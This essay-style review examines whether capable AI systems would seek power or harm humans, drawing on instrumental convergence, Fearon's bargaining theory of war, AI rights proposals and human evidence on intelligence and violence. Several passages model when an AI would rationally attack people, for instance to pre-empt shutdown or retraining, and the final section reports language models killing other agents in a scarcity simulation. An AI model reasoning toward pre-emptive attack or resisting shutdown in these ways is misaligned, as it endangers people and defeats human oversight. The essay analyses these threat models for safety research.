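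Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. In the example above, replacing A with ten Dreamland end states would put the highest reward in Dreamland in 10 out of 13 cases. By the same counting argument, most agents would then choose to enter Dreamland, which would be an easy way to make them safe.

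A defender might reply that a sophisticated agent would see those states as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but points out that accepting it means giving up the counting argument. If ten ways of counting sheep are one option, we can't count an agent's options until we know what it cares about.

His broader complaint is that even a proven tendency to keep options open would fall far short of what the argument for catastrophe needs. He separates three claims:

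- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many agents would be likely to pursue power.
- Many agents would be likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

According to Thorstad, Turner and colleagues conjecture, without extended argument, that agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad wants money, which would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

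He also asked GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said it would not infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. Like Barnett's evidence about GPT-4, this shows that a model can recognise a bad plan, but it is much weaker evidence of what a system would do if it could carry one out.

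### What random desires do and don't predict

Gallow tests instrumental convergence by supposing that a superintelligent system, which he calls Sia, has desires drawn at random from all possible ones, and asking whether we could still predict her choices better than chance. He finds that she would be biased towards three kinds of choices: those that leave less to chance, those that preserve her current desires, and those that allow more choices later.

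None of these is clearly a bias towards killing people. Sia might find a world without people more predictable, but the outcome of an attempt to kill them would depend on how they responded, which could make it a bigger gamble than leaving them alone. People could threaten her desires, but they could also help her satisfy them. And other agents tend to create new decisions, so a world without people might give her fewer choices.

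A bias towards more choices is different from a bias towards survival. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so if her desires are random, she will probably play.

A bias can also be too small to matter. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to choose 500,000,000.

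Gallow also proves that if Sia's desires are random, then for any two complete plans, she is equally likely to prefer either one. A reader of his draft described a world where better technology gives an agent more control later, and expected most random desires to favour acquiring that technology early. Gallow replied that more plans begin by seeking power, but that such plans may also leave more to chance, and that he didn't know which of these opposing biases would be stronger in the reader's example.

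The reader answered that the example could be set up so that neither bias applied and better technology was still useful. The reader also said that Gallow's proof addresses the wrong question, because we want to know whether plans that begin by acquiring technology are more likely to be best than plans that don't. The example with four end states shows how both can be right. The agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two end states, yet its best plan begins by going right three times out of four.

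### When power is worth its price

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea against Gallow and Thorstad. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose a situation that allows everything another does and more. Survival usually meets this condition, since a living agent can do nothing and get roughly the result it would get by being dead. Tarsney also shows that agents may accept some risk or loss to gain such power.

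But most real choices involve trade-offs, and then it may be impossible to say which option gives an agent more power. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent has two options. With the first, it can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. With the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave the other three at 1/6 each.

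| Agent | Expected score if it rules out one outcome | Expected score if it boosts one outcome |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy to please: one outcome scores 0, the rest score 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome scores 1, the rest score 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is satisfied with every outcome but one wants to rule that outcome out, while an agent that is satisfied with only one outcome wants to make it more likely. We can't predict which kind of power an agent will seek without knowing something about its goals.

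An agent's behaviour is easier to predict if it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that this chance would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless their prospects were already very good or seeking power would require large sacrifices. In a world of many powerful rivals, like today's, seeking power is risky and can rule out attractive alternatives, so he thinks instrumental convergence may help us predict relatively little.

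Gaining power doesn't always take it away from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all give way to anyone who asked for different toppings. Each has complete power over the pizza without having to defeat the others. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, but he notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

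Suppose the system that calculates pi needs more electricity. It could seize a town's power station, buy electricity from the town, or build its own solar panels in a desert. If it maximises expected utility and has no constraint against violence, it will use force only if

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{seize}] > \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{buy}],\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{build}]\big)$$

Instrumental convergence gives the system a reason to want the electricity, but all three plans would provide it. Seizing the power station might be easy if the town couldn't resist, or self-defeating if the fighting destroyed the station. To predict whether the system would attack the town, we would need to know what effort and losses an attack would involve, how those compare with what buying or building would require, and how much weight the system gives to the people who live there.

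## When a planner who looks far ahead prefers peace

A system that wants a town's electricity has to compare seizing the power station with buying electricity or building its own supply. How far ahead it looks affects this comparison, because many of the drawbacks of violence appear only later.

Suppose the system in the food crisis could attack a neighbouring country for its grain. The neighbour has 12 million rations in store and normally sells 5 million a year, but after an attack it would sell nothing. A planner that looks one year ahead expects 12 million rations from attacking and 5 million from buying, so it attacks. Over three years, buying brings in 15 million rations and attacking still brings in only 12 million, so a planner that looks that far ahead buys.

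Other costs strengthen the case for buying:

- **Failure:** If the attack has only a 75% chance of success, the expected haul falls to 9 million rations, and buying is better after just two years.
- **Resistance:** The neighbour might burn its stores or bomb the ports through which other food arrives.
- **Reputation:** Other exporters might stop selling to a country that robs its suppliers. If they had been selling it 8 million rations a year, it would lose 24 million over three years.
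- **Lost options:** A planner that leaves people alive can still attack next year. If it kills them and then discovers that it needed them, it can't bring them back.

Turner and colleagues showed that agents that look ahead tend to avoid states that leave them few choices. Killing everyone who might later be useful could lead to such a state, so the point about options reverses an earlier argument.

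This case for peace holds only if the other side has something to offer later or can fight back. If the neighbour had no more grain to sell and no means of defence, looking further ahead would give the planner little reason to leave the stores alone.

### Fearon's bargaining model

Political scientists have long asked why states fight when war harms both sides so much. The states could agree on roughly the result that a war would produce and skip the fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows that under fairly broad conditions, there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war.

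Two states, A and B, both want a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of farmland. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability $p$. The war costs A an amount $c_A$ and B an amount $c_B$, so fighting is worth $p - c_A$ to A and $1 - p - c_B$ to B. If $x$ is A's share in a peaceful deal, both sides prefer the deal whenever

$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

Suppose A would win a war against B with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 0.1 of the prize by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8. War would destroy 0.2 of the prize, which they can divide if they stay at peace.

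Fearon's result assumes that there is a true probability that A would win, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the prize can be divided in any proportion. It doesn't require either side to care about the other. The result also shows that a war can't be explained just by saying that the attacker expected to gain more than it lost. A expects to gain 0.6 from this war, but it could have 0.7 without one.

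### Why rational opponents still fight

Fearon's first explanation is that each side has private information and a reason to lie about it. Suppose A believes it would win with probability 0.9, while B thinks its own chance is 0.5. A will demand at least 0.8 of the prize and B will demand at least 0.4, so no deal can satisfy both.

Something like this happened before the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better information about both armies, but announcing that its forces were good would not have convinced the Russians. Explaining its plans might have convinced them, but would also have made the plans less likely to work.

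Even when both sides know the odds, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to shoot. Repeated meetings don't help, because the one who is killed can't punish the other for breaking the promise.

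An advantage from attacking first creates the same problem between states. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.85 if it strikes first and 0.55 if B does, and each side still loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A will attack unless it gets at least 0.75 of the prize, and B will attack unless A gets at most 0.65. Both sides would prefer some deals to war, but under any deal at least one side would gain by attacking first.

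Fearon also considers whether rivals fight because some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be divided. He finds this explanation less convincing, since rivals can usually offer money, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible prizes are not a separate cause of war. Rivals for a throne could draw lots, but each would have to trust the other to accept losing.

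More intelligence might help with some of these problems. A system that was better at forecasting wars would be less likely to start one through false confidence. But it might also be better at bluffing, and people would find it hard to check how capable it was. Its promise not to attack would be even harder to verify, especially if its developers could retrain it soon afterward.

### When foresight is a reason to attack

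Looking ahead can cause a war if one side is growing stronger. In Fearon's model of preventive war, a declining state attacks because it fears the deals it will have to accept later.

Suppose the prize is worth 1 every year, and whoever wins a war keeps it for good. A has a 0.3 chance of winning a war this year and a 0.9 chance from next year on. A war reduces B's payoff once, by 0.5. If B has a discount factor of 0.9, each year's payoff counts for 0.9 of the previous year's, so owning the prize forever is worth 10. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.5, or 6.5, to B.

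A can offer B at most the whole prize this year, worth 1, to keep the peace. From next year, A will be strong enough to leave B only 0.05 a year, which adds 0.45 in total after discounting. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.45 to B, while war is worth 6.5, so B attacks. With a discount factor of 0.3, war would be worth only 0.5, and B would take this year's prize and keep the peace.

A could avoid the war if it could bind itself to stay generous. Fearon points out that a rising state might even want to give away some of its new strength. But if nothing can hold A to its promise, only a far-sighted B attacks.

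If an AI system was growing more powerful, people could be in B's position and have a reason to shut it down early. An AI could be in B's position if its developers were about to build a stronger one. The website If Anyone Builds It calls preventing rival AIs an urgent goal with a deadline outside the AI's control, which might force it to act before it was ready. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasons to human governments, and argues that commitment problems in particular add to the risk of a pre-emptive war over advanced AI.

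### When one side is almost certain to win

A very powerful system might win a war with probability 0.999 and lose only 0.001 of the prize by fighting. If people would also lose 0.001, the expected value of war is 0.998 of the prize for the system and zero for people. A deal could still leave both better off, but the system will demand at least 0.998 of the prize.

Whether people could live on a share of 0.002 depends on the size of the prize. If the prize was the energy in the solar system, that share would be far more than humanity now uses. If it was the 80 million rations in the food crisis, the share would be 160,000 rations for 100 million people. Nearly everyone would starve, even though the deal counts as peaceful in the model.

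Such a deal is also fragile, because keeping the peace can use up part of the prize. *The Causes of War*, a set of university lecture notes, lists this as a separate reason why rational opponents might fight. In the original example, the two sides could spend up to 0.2 of the prize on guards, inspections and other ways of keeping the peace, and still do better than by fighting. Here they could spend only 0.002. If watching people closely enough to feel safe used up 0.003 of the prize, 0.997 would be left to share, which is less than the system could expect from war.

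Greater capability can therefore weaken the case for peace by making war easier and less risky. It could do the same for peace, for example by improving surveillance or letting the system move somewhere people couldn't reach. Either effect might be larger.

### A repeated game in which one player can remove the other

Fearon's gunslingers gain nothing from keeping each other alive, but the gains from trade can give even a player who could safely kill the other a reason not to.

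Suppose a player can cooperate with a partner, which pays 3 in every round, or remove the partner for good. Removal pays 5 in the round when it happens and $S$ in each later round, when the player is alone. With discount factor $\delta$, cooperating for ever is at least as good as removing the partner at once if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; 5 + \frac{\delta S}{1-\delta}$$

If $S$ is less than 3, this simplifies to

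$$\delta \;\geq\; \frac{2}{5 - S}$$

With $S = 2$, the player should cooperate if its discount factor is at least 2/3. With $S = 4$, it should never cooperate, because it earns more than 3 in every round if it removes the partner.

| Discount factor | Cooperate for ever | Remove now, $S = 2$ | Remove now, $S = 4$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 23 | 41 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 203 | 401 |

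Looking further ahead makes peace more attractive when $S$ is 2, but when $S$ is 4 it only increases what the player loses by cooperating. A patient planner keeps a partner if it gains more with the partner present than gone. Otherwise, it has more reason than an impatient planner to get rid of the partner.

The game also has to have no known end. If the player knows the game will last exactly ten rounds and doesn't discount the future, its best plan with $S = 2$ is to cooperate for nine rounds and remove the partner in the last. This earns 32, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. Deadlines have also changed how language models play simulated war games.

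The threat of being switched off can also reverse the result. Suppose $S$ is 2 and the discount factor is 0.99, but after every round there is a 10% chance that the partner will switch the player off, leaving it with nothing. Cooperation is now worth about 27.5 instead of 300, while removing the partner is still worth 203 if it also removes this danger. An off switch that protects people from a system they can control could therefore give one they can't control a reason to attack them.

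### What people could offer a machine

For an AI deciding whether to keep people around, $S$ depends on how well it could manage without them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that even a machine that did every job better than people might have a use for them, because of what economists call comparative advantage.

Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or 50 repairs in an hour, while a person can produce one design or five repairs. The AI is better at both. But the AI gives up two designs for each repair it does, while the person gives up only a fifth of a design. If they trade at one design per repair, the person spends an hour on repairs and receives five designs, four more than they could have made. The AI gets five repairs for five designs, instead of the ten it would give up by doing the repairs itself.

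This explains why the two would trade if both were there and respected each other's property, but it doesn't show that the AI would want the person there. The trade saves the AI five designs an hour, or 40 in an eight-hour day. If the land and energy that keep the person alive could instead run a machine that made 500 designs a day, the AI would do better with the machine. In the repeated game, taking over what people use can push $S$ above the value of cooperating with them.

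The advantage also depends on the AI's time being scarce. If it could easily build a small robot to do repairs, it would no longer have to give up two designs for each repair.

People who expect machines to have no use for us often point out that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that the main obstacle is that we can't tell ants what we want or agree on a payment. The usual explanation is that ants have nothing we couldn't take, but Grace thinks this is broadly wrong, because ants could do plenty of useful work that we couldn't get by stealing from them, such as cleaning inside pipes or chasing other insects off crops. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so the obstacle to trading with ants wouldn't apply.

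Grace's argument shows that a large gap in ability doesn't rule out trade. But if engineers could build a robot that cleaned pipes better than ants and never wandered off, being able to talk to the ants would be worth much less.

### Legal rights as a basis for peace

Salib and Goldstein want the law to make trade with AI systems possible before those systems become too powerful to need it. They focus mainly on moderately powerful systems, which people can't reliably control but which can't be sure of defeating humanity.

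Under current law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the state would help. A capable system would foresee this and have a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein model this with the following made-up payoffs, in which a human "attack" includes shutting the AIs down.

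| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off.

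Threatening to punish the AIs would not help, since they already expect people to shut them down. A right not to be deleted might help a little, but Salib and Goldstein think it would be too fragile. Suppose people exploit the AIs without destroying them, and the two sides divide the 5,000 that people would otherwise have taken. If the AIs get 1,500 and people get 3,500, the AIs prefer obeying to a war worth 1,000 to them, and people prefer this arrangement to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if a one-sided attack yields only 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division works, because giving the AIs more than 1,000 leaves people with less than 3,000. The AIs might also doubt that people would keep respecting a right that required them to give up so much.

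Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to exterminate each other would be useless, since no court would survive to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as a new vaccine in exchange for computing time. In the model, each side gains 3 from each deal, so after 1,667 deals each has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

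They leave out discounting, and expect that including it would generally only increase the number of deals needed. But that is true only for very patient players. A payment of 3 in every round forever is worth more than 5,000 only if the discount factor is above 0.9994. If it is 0.999, even an endless series of deals is worth just 3,000.

The model also assumes that the winner of a war earns nothing after the initial 5,000. If an AI could earn 2 a round on its own after winning, trade would take more than 5,000 rounds to overtake conquest. If it could earn 4, trade would never catch up. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that high-power systems might not need anything from people, but they think human labour could keep its value long after AIs surpass us at every task.

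Even when trade is worth more than conquest, each side does better by attacking if it expects the other to attack. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side and the only danger is an attack at the start. Trading is then better only if the other side is less than 50% likely to attack. Fearon thinks states could usually resolve this kind of problem by talking, because both want the same outcome. People and AIs would also have to believe each other's assessments of what trade was worth.

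The rights could also make it possible to deter an AI from fraud or violence with fines and other penalties, once it had property and contracts to lose. This deterrent would be strongest for a system that expected to keep its property and couldn't easily take everyone else's.

### What it would cost to spare humanity

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a superintelligent system indifferent to people would kill them even if they posed little threat and it had plenty of other resources. He is partly responding to Grace.

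His reasoning follows the model he built with Benson-Tilsen, in which an indifferent agent that could harvest the asteroids might harvest the Earth too. The system could also kill everyone without touching them, by surrounding the sun with machines to collect its light, which would freeze the Earth.

Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligent system could build another, which might be a real rival to the first. He thinks it would be easier for the first system to kill people than to watch them well enough to prevent this. He accepts that people might have something to trade, but expects the system to rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. Horses became much rarer after cars replaced them, and many of the remaining ones are alive because people like them. An AI that liked people in this way would spare them, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to build one.

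A commenter named Paul replied that Soares should estimate how much the system would gain by killing people. He guessed that its resources would increase by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month, which would make little difference over the lifetime of the universe. He thought a powerful system could also prevent people from causing trouble using less than a trillionth of its resources.

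If this is right, even a tiny preference for leaving people alone could be enough to make the system do so. Paul pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more on protecting the environment and on respecting gods they don't believe in. If the gain is only a billionth, the system would have to care extremely little about people for Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem to imply that it would take what they need.

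Practical reasons for keeping people alive could also outweigh such a small loss. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that people would later prove worth 1% of everything the system owned, the expected value of sparing them would be ten times the billionth it would give up. But a one-in-a-million chance that people would build a rival and make the system lose half its resources would outweigh that benefit fifty times over. Paul's case therefore depends on policing that is nearly perfect and uses few resources.

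Soares answered that his essay was only about a system that doesn't care about people at all. He thought it moderately likely that a real system would care slightly about something resembling humans, but that it might then replace us with a version it preferred. Paul thought it just as important that a system could have a slight preference against humans, since it might dislike people or want the Earth for a giant data centre.

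Paul thought an AI takeover was about 50% likely to involve billions of deaths, mostly for reasons other than an indifferent system collecting spare resources. If several AIs were at war, one that expanded a few days faster might win a much larger share of the resources, so it could have a strong reason to sacrifice people for speed. A weaker AI might kill people during a takeover because it had no safer way to control them. Soares thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage, so he didn't expect long fights over resources.

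Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* first guessed that a takeover by a misaligned AI would have a 50% chance of killing more than 99% of people. The commenter later lowered this to about 20%, with a 40% chance that more than half of people would die. The commenter based the change on arguments about trade and an intuition that AIs would probably be slightly cooperative. These numbers are personal guesses that nobody in the thread had a way to test.

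## What human evidence says about intelligence and violence

In theory, a patient player keeps a partner as long as it gains more with the partner than without. Experiments with people can show whether more intelligent players cooperate more, and under what conditions.

### Cooperation in repeated games

*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) compares the results of 36 repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, run at colleges and universities between 1959 and 2003, with each school's average SAT score. The SAT is an American university entrance test that correlates strongly with IQ. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every extra 100 points in their school's average. But schools with high scores may also differ in wealth or culture, so this comparison can't show that intelligence caused the extra cooperation.

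*Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019) tested the link more directly. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos gave students a reasoning test and brought them back two days later in separate groups of higher and lower scorers. They didn't explain how they formed the groups, and when they later asked roughly 100 of the students about this, only one or two mentioned intelligence.

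In each round of their prisoner's dilemma, both players earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. After every round there was a 75% chance of another. Both groups began by cooperating about equally often, but the high scorers' cooperation rate rose to between 80 and 90%, while the low scorers' stayed at about 40%.

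The gap in cooperation between high and low scorers largely vanished when the chance of another round was only 50%. Both groups then cooperated little, except in one session of high scorers. A shorter game discourages trust because cooperating is the better bet only when the partner is more likely to cooperate too. Suppose a partner will either cooperate until betrayed or always defect. With a 75% chance of another round, cooperating is the better bet if the partner is at least 16% likely to be a cooperator. When the chance of another round falls to 50%, that threshold rises to 38%.

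Proto and colleagues attribute the gap in the longer game mainly to mistakes in carrying out a strategy. After a round in which both players had cooperated, low scorers were more likely to defect, which gained them 2 points immediately but risked losing cooperation in later rounds. High scorers were at least as strict as low scorers with partners who defected. In two other games, where breaking an established pattern of cooperation brought no immediate gain, the two groups did about equally well.

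When asked about their motives, high- and low-scoring students were about equally likely to say that they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. The high scorers seem to have been better at following a profitable plan, but no kinder than the low scorers. This supports the argument that foresight makes peace more likely even without moral concern, but it gives no reason to expect peace when violence would bring greater gains.

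### Whether reasoning makes people less generous

A one-round prisoner's dilemma offers no reward for patience. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* explains the finding in its title by suggesting that intelligent people better understand why defection is the rational choice in an artificial experiment.

Other one-round games have given different results. Proto and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Burks and colleagues in which truck drivers played a game. One player sends money to another, who can then send some back. Drivers with higher IQs sent more at the start, although a purely selfish player would send nothing. When they moved second, they returned more to generous partners and less to stingy ones.

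David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak studied how long people thought, not how intelligent they were. In a 2012 experiment, players decided how much of their money to put into a shared pot that benefited the whole group, though each player could earn more by keeping it. Some had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least that long. Among those who obeyed the time limits, the quick group gave 15.31 percentage points more of their money than the slow group.

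Rand's explanation is that people usually deal with each other repeatedly, so they learn to cooperate by habit. When they stop to think, they may notice that they would gain more by being selfish this time. Researchers have found that some language models also share less when they reason before answering.

Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017), in their *Registered replication report*, combined 21 new attempts to repeat the experiment. Among players who obeyed the time limits, the quick group again gave more, by 10.37 points. But almost two thirds of the people under time pressure took too long, while 7.5% of the other group failed to wait. Excluding these players meant comparing people who naturally decide fast with nearly everyone in the other group. With all players included, the difference was −0.37 points, which is practically zero. Including everyone also reduces the original result to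 8.6 points.

Rand combined 67 studies in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* and found that intuition promoted cooperation. Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues (2020), in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, examined 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and found an effect of 2.19 points, about a third of Rand's main estimate. The effect was no longer detectable when they excluded six experiments that told people to rely on emotion over reason, an instruction that may do more than make people think less. *Altruism, fast and slow?* found an average effect of intuition close to zero in 22 studies of altruism.

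These results give little reason to think that reflection generally makes people either selfish or generous. Harming someone may be different from refusing to share. Capraro (2024), in *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, combined studies of several kinds of social behaviour and concluded that intuition favours avoiding harm to oneself and others, especially when harming others is risky. If so, some of people's reluctance to hurt others comes from quick reactions that a machine might lack.

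### Intelligence and violent crime

Laboratory games involve small sums of money and no injuries. One of the largest studies of actual violence comes from Sweden, where military service was compulsory for men and almost all of them took an intelligence test at about 18. In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (2012), Frisell, Pawitan and Långström linked the test results of 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975 to court records. They counted convictions for offences such as assault, robbery and homicide, but not sexual crimes.

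Across the whole range of ability, men with lower scores were more likely to have a conviction. Among the brothers the researchers analysed, men with no violent conviction had an average score of 5.2 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.8 for men with at least one. Adjusting for family income, single motherhood and town size hardly changed the link. Finnish data show a similar pattern. *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, a newsletter article, describes a study of more than 20,000 men in which the odds of offending fell almost steadily as IQ rose.

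Frisell and colleagues then compared brothers, who share much of their upbringing. Among full brothers, the link was only about half as strong. Full brothers in the study had an average conviction risk of 6.6%. For a man who scores one standard deviation lower than a man at that average risk, the ordinary comparison implies a risk of about 13%, while the comparison between full brothers implies about 10%.

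Errors in the test could explain part of this drop, but probably not all of it. Half-brothers who grew up together also showed a weaker link than half-brothers who grew up apart, which suggests that something in the home affects both intelligence and violence. Even the comparison between full brothers can't rule out other causes, such as impulsiveness. Impulsive people may do worse on tests and get into more fights, and one brother can be more impulsive than another.

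Convictions also miss people who get away with their crimes. Frisell and colleagues think it likely that less intelligent offenders are easier to identify and do worse under interrogation. *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth* found fewer rearrests for serious crimes among young offenders with higher estimated IQs. The paper suggests that intelligence may protect them from making risky decisions or make them less likely to be caught.

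An AI without concern for people might resemble a person with psychopathic traits, such as a lack of empathy, more than it resembles an average Swedish conscript. Frisell and colleagues mention clinical studies suggesting that higher intelligence may be associated with more violence in people with psychopathic personalities. The evidence is limited, but it is a reason not to assume that intelligence has the same effect regardless of what a person cares about.

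### Pinker's escalator of reason

Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the centuries, partly because of what he called an "escalator of reason". Someone who asks others not to hurt them can't expect to persuade anyone by saying that only their own pain matters. In his account, as people become better educated and more used to abstract thinking, they extend this reasoning to more of humanity and come to see feuds and wars as problems to solve instead of contests to win.

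Pinker connected this to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores of about three points a decade during much of the 20th century. Some of the largest gains were in abstract reasoning. He suggested that this reasoning might have improved people's moral judgement, and cited Jones's study and the study of truck drivers as support.

The dates fit the theory only loosely. The first half of that century included two world wars. Violent crime then rose sharply in the United States and much of western Europe from the 1960s, while test scores were still rising. Pinker acknowledged the crime wave and blamed it largely on changes in culture, so he didn't claim that better reasoning always leads to less violence.

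The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb questioned whether war has declined at all. The largest wars are so rare that a few peaceful decades are weak evidence of a decline. If wars on the scale of the Second World War happened at random, once a century on average, the chance of going 70 years without one would be about 50%.

Another objection is that people can use their intelligence to defend what they already believe. In a 2013 experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, people who were good with numbers were also good at reading a table about a skin cream. When the same figures were labeled as gun control data, their skill helped them much more if the right answer suited their politics. Attempts to repeat this finding have had mixed results.

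Pinker said that reason leads to peace only if the reasoners care about their own wellbeing and belong to a community whose members can affect one another and discuss their reasons. People who plan to kill others they consider inferior and powerless may apply the logic of impartiality to one another but not to their victims.

### The German Hunger Plan

In the spring of 1941, German officials preparing to invade the Soviet Union faced a food crisis, because a British blockade had cut off overseas imports and German-controlled Europe didn't produce enough to feed itself. Herbert Backe, an agronomist and the leading official in the food ministry, was the main author of what historians call the Hunger Plan. Hermann Göring, who ran the war economy, and the army's economic planners supported it. Alex J. Kay in *Exploitation, Resettlement, Mass Murder* (2006) and Adam Tooze in *The Wages of Destruction*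 (2006) reconstruct how these officials arrived at the plan.

Backe noted that Russia had exported large amounts of grain before the First World War. Its population had since grown by about 30 million, mostly in the cities, and these people were eating the former surplus. He therefore saw a way to obtain grain without increasing the harvest. Guidelines of 23 May 1941 divided the country into a southern zone that produced more food than it needed and a northern zone, including Moscow and Leningrad, that depended on the south's surplus. Germany would cut off the north and take that surplus.

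The planners knew what would happen to the people in the north. Minutes of a 2 May meeting of senior officials recorded that tens of millions would starve if Germany took what it needed. The guidelines stated that tens of millions would become "superfluous" and have to die or move to Siberia. The guidelines also ruled out saving these people with grain from the south, because this would leave less for Europe. Göring later spoke of 20 to 30 million deaths.

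Germany never carried out the plan in full, because it failed to win quickly, never captured Moscow or Leningrad, and had too few troops to seal off whole regions. Many people survived by fleeing to the countryside or buying food on the black market. But German forces starved those they could confine, above all prisoners of war and the people of besieged Leningrad. In *Bloodlands* (2010), Timothy Snyder estimates that the Germans starved 4.2 million Soviet citizens to death.

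Historians disagree about how settled the plan was. Klaus Jochen Arnold and Gert Lübbers have questioned how much the minutes of 2 May prove about the army's intentions, while Kay defends their importance.

Some of Backe's assumptions were wrong, and a better forecaster might have rejected the plan. Germany was buying Soviet grain until the day it invaded. By late 1941 it was so short of workers that Hitler approved the use of Soviet prisoners as labour, but huge numbers were already dead or too weak to work. A planner that looked further ahead might have kept them alive for their labour.

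But the deaths were planned, not the result of a forecasting error. In the terms of the food-crisis example, Backe's calculations started by giving the lives of Soviet citizens a weight close to zero. That weight came from Nazi racism. The case therefore shows that educated officials could use reasoning about food to plan mass murder once they gave the victims' lives almost no weight, but not that such reasoning leads to mass murder on its own.

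Gustave Gilbert, an American psychologist, gave IQ tests to the leading Nazis awaiting trial at Nuremberg and found that they had at least average intelligence. Göring scored 138, higher than about 99% of people. People who rise to high office are often intelligent, so the scores don't suggest that intelligence made these men violent, but they do show that it didn't prevent their violence.

### How much of this applies to AI

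Neither player in a prisoner's dilemma experiment could get rid of the other, and both could defect in the next round. An AI much more powerful than people might have less to fear from retaliation. The students in Proto's experiments also mostly played against people of similar ability, without knowing anyone's test results. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that revealing how intelligent the players were reduced cooperation, because the more intelligent players were less trusting of partners with lower ability. In a game where the players preferred different outcomes, but the outcomes were only slightly unequal, the more intelligent players tried to force the one they preferred. A system that knew it was far more intelligent than people might do the same.

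Most people also feel guilt, fear punishment and need friends. Intelligent people usually have these motives as well as better foresight, so their lower rate of violence may depend on both. An AI might plan just as well without guilt, fear or a need for friends. But language models learn from human writing and developers train them to behave well, so they may acquire some human habits of cooperation. We can't learn from studies of people how strong those habits would be when a model could gain by acting against them.

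To isolate the effect of intelligence, researchers would have to make someone reason better without changing what they care about or how much power they have. They can hardly do this with people, but they can come closer with language models by giving the same model more time to reason or by placing models of different ability in the same simulated crisis.

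## How language models behave under scarcity and in conflict

One experiment with language models resembles the food crisis. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let models control agents on a grid. At each step, an agent uses 1 unit of energy if it stays put and 2 if it moves, and it dies if it runs out. Agents can eat energy sources, give energy to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

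In the test of extreme scarcity, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each on a grid with no food. The prompt explained the rules but set no goal, not even survival. A second version added one sentence telling the model it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
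| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
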